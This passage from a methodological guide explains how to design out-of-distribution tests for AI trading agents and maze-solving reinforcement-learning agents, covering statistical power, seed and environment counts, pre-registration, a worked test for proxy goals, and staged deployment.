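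The list of rival explanations should include everything that could produce the same record without the claimed ability. For a trading strategy, these are luck, look-ahead, a language model's memory of the test period, market exposure, and conditions that may end. For a maze agent, they include memorised routes and a proxy goal. Developers should write down what each explanation predicts. If a rival predicts the same result as the intended explanation in every test the developers can run, they can't rule it out and should say so.

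### Choosing changes that separate the explanations

These are the main kinds of test and what a pass can establish, provided the test is large enough:

| Test | Explanations a pass can rule out | Explanations it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Later period | Luck in the original data; a model's memory, if the period follows its training cutoff | Conditions that have not ended yet; a reaction still to come |
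| Earlier period | Luck in the original data; dependence on conditions that arose later | A model's memory; later changes and reactions |
| Other place | Luck; peculiarities of the original place | Peculiarities that both places share; a reaction at home |
| Other regime | Dependence on the original regime, such as a rising market | Features that stay linked in both regimes; regimes nobody tested |
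| Reversed correlation | Reliance on the reversed feature, including a proxy goal based on it | Reliance on other features; other proxy goals |
| Live use | Look-ahead; memory of outcomes; unrealistic trading costs; a reaction at the current scale | Luck, if the test is short; a reaction at a larger scale; regimes that have not occurred |

Failures need to be interpreted separately, because a strategy that fails in another country may be worthless, or it may depend on short selling that the country restricts.

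Reversing a correlation is the most direct way to expose a spurious feature. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test can also be informative if correlations that do not reflect causes become much weaker in the new environment.

Agents that use software tools can encounter several changes at once. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) distinguishes changes in user requests, available actions, tool outputs, and the whole domain. These changes can compound as the agent works. An agent that misreads a request may call the wrong tool and then receive an unfamiliar error message. Developers should test each change separately before combining them, or they won't know which one caused a failure.

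A later test period often contains the same companies, customers or machines as the training data. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) split several data sets by date and found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of loans had records on both sides. The split did not remove the effect of this overlap for either. Keeping the same companies in the test is reasonable if an investor will go on trading them, but a developer who claims that an agent can judge any company should also test it on companies left out of the training data.

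Language models need an especially late test period. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark on laboratory experiments with genes, uses experiments published before 2021 for training and those published after 2021 for testing. But language models have probably already been trained on much of the literature in the test set, so the benchmark adds 19 experiments published after September 2025. Nineteen experiments are enough to detect only a large change in performance.

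A time-based test also needs a baseline. *Drift Happens* (2026) divides its data into periods and sets aside 30% of each. It trains a model on the remaining data up to a certain date, then tests it on the set-aside examples from the same periods and on all the examples from later ones. The drop from the first score to the second measures decay over time. Comparing the later score with the score on the training examples would overstate decay, because the model may have memorised some of those examples.

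### Writing down the expected result

The benchmark for an out-of-distribution test should usually be lower than the in-sample result. The average anomaly in McLean and Pontiff's study earned 58.2 basis points a month in-sample. The 26% decline they found after the sample ended but before publication would leave about 43, and the 58% decline after publication left about 24. An investor testing a similar but unpublished anomaly should therefore expect about 43. Requiring 58.2 would reject sound strategies, while accepting any return above zero would include strategies that had lost most of their return.

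A good plan also states the smallest difference that matters and what the researchers will conclude from each result. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) filed these details and a stopping rule with a public registry before the first of its 40 confirmatory runs. *Sandman* (2026), which compared training methods, fixed the methods, the main measure, the seeds and the stopping rules even before the pilot run. The researchers could add notes about deviations but not rewrite the plan.

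A test plan should allow for results nobody expected. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) predicted that agents in one experiment would keep a low-cost solution they had been given. None of the five agents kept it, and three ended in outcomes the plan had not listed. Without the written prediction, the researchers could easily have described this result as the one they expected.

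Some economists have argued that registration is pointless for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. A dishonest researcher can still try the versions first and then register the one that worked. In the registration template, Vaccaro therefore asks researchers for their history of pilot tests, which makes lying riskier but can't prevent it.

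A private record of predictions proves less than a public one. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) includes a digital fingerprint of each prediction file, and notes that readers can use it to check that the file hasn't changed since it was fingerprinted, but not when it was written.

### How many months, environments and seeds

The number of observations determines a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a strategy with monthly volatility σ, the number of months needed to detect a difference of d in average return is

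T = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ²/d².

A one-sided 5% test gives z₁ = 1.645, and 80% power gives z₂ = 0.84. With volatility of 3%, or 300 basis points, telling a return of 58.2 from half of it takes

(1.645 + 0.84)² × (300/29.1)² ≈ 656 months,

or nearly 55 years. Averaging many strategies cancels much of the noise. If N strategies are equally volatile and have a mean correlation of ρ, the number of months is multiplied by

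[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

For 97 strategies with a mean correlation of 0.033, this factor is 0.043, which reduces 656 months to 28:

| Returns to tell apart, in basis points a month | One strategy | Average of 97 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 58.2 and 0 | 164 months | 7 months |
| 58.2 and 29.1 | 656 months | 28 months |
| 43 and 24 | about 1,600 months | 69 months |

The 28 months depend on the low correlation and would become about 200 at a correlation of 0.3. The average also hides differences between strategies, since it halves whether every strategy loses half its return or half of them lose all of theirs.

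For agents, seeds and environments supply the observations. Reveron-Fonseca divides the variance of an average score into four parts:

σ²_seed/S + σ²_env/M + σ²_both/(S × M) + σ²_noise/(S × M × R)

S is the number of training seeds, M is the number of environments, and R is the number of attempts each agent makes in each environment. The variances reflect how much trained agents differ, how much environments differ in difficulty, how much better some environments suit some agents than others, and chance within a single attempt.

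In the comparison of agents with and without a memory, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needed 3 seeds to detect a gap of 20 points, 11 seeds for 10 points, and 43 seeds for 5 points. These figures apply only to the 64 maps tested, where differences in difficulty affect both kinds of agent and partly cancel in the comparison.

Supporting a claim about new maps requires testing on more maps. Among the agents without a memory, the variance between maps (σ²_env) was 0.091. With 64 maps, this variance alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7.4 points around the average success rate, however many agents the researcher trains. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take at least 140 maps.

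The choice of score matters too. Reveron-Fonseca also gave each agent a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had learned the task, but replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 that had a memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that had learned the task would have taken 93 seeds instead of 11.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains to reinforcement learning researchers how to calculate the number of seeds they need, which varies by task. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, comparing two training methods then takes 16 seeds per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain.

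Estimates of that standard deviation are uncertain. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) warns that seed counts based on six pilot runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude. If scores are roughly normal, a 95% interval from six runs puts the true variance between 0.4 and 6 times the estimate, so a test planned with 16 seeds might need anywhere from 6 to 96.

The difference between seeds and environments is especially clear for trading agents. Two runs of the same model in Wang's benchmark ended 5.2 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. With that much variation, eleven runs per agent would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between two agents' returns, using the one-sided test above. But all 22 runs would share one market history, so the result might not hold in the next period, and only testing in more periods or more markets could show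 whether it does.

### Testing one maze agent from start to finish

Suppose developers have trained a mouse to find cheese in mazes like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse can see the whole maze, and the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner during training. The developers claim that the mouse seeks the cheese wherever it is.

They trained ten agents, tested each on 100 mazes and kept the best, which scored 95%. The average was 91%. The best of ten equally good agents would be expected to score about 95% by luck, so they should expect about 91% from this one on new mazes of the same kind. They freeze the agent and list three explanations of its success, with a prediction for each test:

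| | New mazes, cheese in the corner | New mazes, cheese elsewhere | Same mazes, cheese hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | Reaches the cheese | Reaches the cheese | Has no steady destination |
| Seeks the corner | Reaches the cheese | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner |
| Memorised its routes | Gets lost | Gets lost | Gets lost |

If the cheese often lies on the way to the corner, the mouse will find it by accident, as the CoinRun agents found coins. The developers therefore use only mazes in which the cheese and the corner are about equally far from the mouse and the shortest route to each does not pass the other. They also remove unsolvable mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had some unsolvable test mazes and used agents trained only with the cheese away from the corner to show what score was achievable. In this example, such agents find the cheese in 88% of the mazes.

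The developers set the required success rate at 75% and choose 256 mazes, the number Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. With one-sided 5% tests, the mouse passes if it reaches the cheese first in at least 204 mazes and fails if it does so in at most 180. Any result in between is inconclusive. An agent with a true success rate of 85% would pass more than 99% of the time.

In each maze they record whether the mouse first reaches the cheese, the corner or neither within the time limit. Competence is the share of mazes in which it reaches either one. The goal score is the share of those in which it chose the cheese. These are four possible results:

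| Cheese first | Corner first | Neither | Competence | Goal score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 218 | 15 | 23 | 91% | 94% | Pass |
| 31 | 202 | 23 | 91% | 13% | Fail, probably a wrong goal |
| 40 | 36 | 180 | 30% | 53% | Fail, probably a lost skill |
| 190 | 43 | 23 | 91% | 82% | Nothing settled |

The developers interpret these results only if the controls worked. If the mouse also fails on new mazes with the cheese in the corner, it probably memorised its routes, and the developers can learn little about its goal from the other mazes. If the reference agents do badly, the mazes are too hard.

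Before calling the second result goal misgeneralization, the researchers confirm that the training reward was for reaching the cheese. They also hide the cheese to see whether the mouse still goes to the corner, and briefly retrain a copy with the cheese in other places to check that the copy learns quickly.

If the third result occurs, the developers should check the mouse's routes before concluding that it has lost the skill. A mouse that always went to the bottom wall would also count as reaching neither, although it might be pursuing a goal competently.

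After the fourth result, they test the mouse on 1,000 new mazes, if the plan allowed for it, and report both tests. They should also break down the results by the position of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents reached it at only some of them. A 74% success rate could therefore mean that the mouse fails occasionally wherever the cheese is, or that it always fails when the cheese is in a particular part of the maze, covering about a quarter of the positions.

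A pass applies only to this one frozen mouse. To make a claim about their training method, the developers would have to train more agents with it and test them all. Even if 16 out of 16 passed, up to 17% of the agents the method produces could still fail, at 95% confidence.

### What published trading tests report

Two reviews from November 2026 show that most published tests of AI trading agents leave out much of this. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. These are some of the findings:

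| | Papers | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Estimated costs from data | 7 | 9% |
| Disclosed the size of their search or adjusted for it | 17 | 23% |
| Combined costs, a control for look-ahead or memory, and a count of trials | 5 | 7% |

The median test lasted 12 months. A strategy with a monthly volatility of 3% would have to earn about 215 basis points a month for a 12-month test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing its return from zero. That is more than twice what momentum earned in Jegadeesh and Titman's sample.

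In 51 papers, the test period was not known to come after the model's training cutoff. Fifty of these had no adequate control for possible memorization. Some of the 51 gave no cutoff, so their test periods may have come after it.

Zhang registered five predictions before examining the papers, and only two were correct. Zhang predicted that fewer than 10% of the papers would report how many strategies were tried, but 40% reported a count or an adjusted result, although 13 of the 23 plain counts counted only repeated runs with different seeds. The papers came from one curated collection. Language models coded them, with checks on the models' quotations and a second coding of 18 papers. Zhang sells research tools in this field but has released the data.

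The other review, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 18 influential papers in more detail. None fully documented the timing of information, the models' possible memory of the period, the choice of assets, trading costs or the selection among configurations. Of the ten papers with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. Four papers reported results for at least two market regimes according to the review's text, but six did according to its table of judgments. Xu and colleagues chose the papers to compare designs, so these figures do not estimate rates for the whole field.

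One of the 18 papers, on an agent called FinMem, shows why repeated runs are not enough. Its researchers repeated the experiment five times, but they chose the agent's attitude to risk by looking at which setting earned the most in the test period. Repeated runs show how much chance affects the results of a given setting, but they do not correct for choosing that setting on the test data.

The number of trials depends on what the researchers could have selected. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts combined with three memory settings, with each combination run five times. Researchers who choose the combination with the best average are choosing among 12 candidates, but if they publish the best single run, they are choosing among 60. The log should also include abandoned versions and any decision to stop early.

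Zhang proposes that every trading paper state the test dates and number of assets, the model and its cutoff, the cost at which the profit disappears, the number of configurations tried, a result adjusted for that number, and a suitable comparison. The equivalent for other agents would be to list all seeds and environments, including failed runs, and to report results separately for each change, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

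### Objections and staged deployment

Developers cannot test every change an agent might encounter. If an agent succeeds in all of 300 independent environments, they can have 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% requires success in all of about 30,000. Both figures apply only to environments drawn in the same way as the test. Success in a thousand mazes with stationary cheese provides no direct evidence about how the agent will handle cheese that moves. The developers can build and run tests for more changes, or they can make a narrower claim.

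Developers can limit the damage from changes they did not test by deploying the agent in stages. They give it more money, users or authority in steps, and decide before each step what would make them stop. A trading agent might first record its orders without sending them, then trade a small account, and later a large one.

Stopping rules can end sound strategies. A strategy that earns an average of 58.2 basis points a month with 3% monthly volatility has about a 5% chance of losing more than 10% in a given year, so a rule that stops after such a loss would end about one in twenty of these strategies each year. Stopping rules can also act too late. An investor who checked momentum only at the end of each month would have lost 61% in July 1932 before any limit applied.

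Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance at 5% over ten checks, the developers could test at 0.5% each time. Each check would then need about 1.9 times as much data as a single 5% test to detect a given decline with 80% power.

Another objection is that testers may not think of the proxy goal. The maze test above can identify a mouse that seeks the corner only because the developers suspected that goal. Brown and Young's tests of every pair of objects rely less on guessing, because they can reveal an unexpected preference for a colour or shape. The tests took 27,600 attempts per agent, and two more colours would raise the number of pairs from 276 to 630. They might still miss a preference for a direction or a wall, because they compare only objects.

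Testers can expose an unknown proxy goal by choosing environments where the agent has high regret, provided the reward remains correct in unusual environments. Staged deployment gives developers more chances to notice strange behaviour, but only if they record what the agent does as well as how much reward it gets.

Live use can change the environment in which the agent is being tested. Recording orders without sending them guards against look-ahead and memory of outcomes, since the outcomes don't exist yet, but it can't show how those orders would move prices. Real orders in a small account show the agent's trading costs but reveal little about what would happen if it managed a thousand times as much money.

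Raising the amount traded in steps can help, but monthly returns are so noisy that detecting a loss of 10 basis points a month would take more than 460 years. The developers should instead compare the price at which each order was filled with the price when the agent decided to trade. If that difference typically varies by 50 basis points between trades, about 620 trades are enough to detect an average cost of 5 basis points. This comparison measures only the immediate effect of trading. Competitors who discover the strategy may take years to respond, so the developers need to keep monitoring after the last increase.

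Repeated use eventually turns any test into training data. Even if nobody trains on the test, developers who try 20 versions and keep the one with the highest score are partly selecting for luck. Later models can also train on the tasks from a live test once developers release them, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes. And some model providers may have had private access to material before its publication date.

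The remedy is to hold some tests back, use each for only one decision, and then replace it. A maze designer can do this easily by generating new levels, but a market researcher who uses up a five-year holdout must wait five years for another. Staged deployment supplies new data at each stage, but if the developers adjust the agent after a stage, that stage's data become part of its training, and only the next stage can test the new version.

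If the mouse fails and the developers add mazes with the cheese elsewhere to its training, a second test with the cheese elsewhere is no longer out-of-distribution. That test can show that the retraining worked. To find out whether the mouse now seeks cheese in unfamiliar conditions, the developers need to test a change that was not part of the retraining, such as cheese that moves or a second object that looks like cheese.
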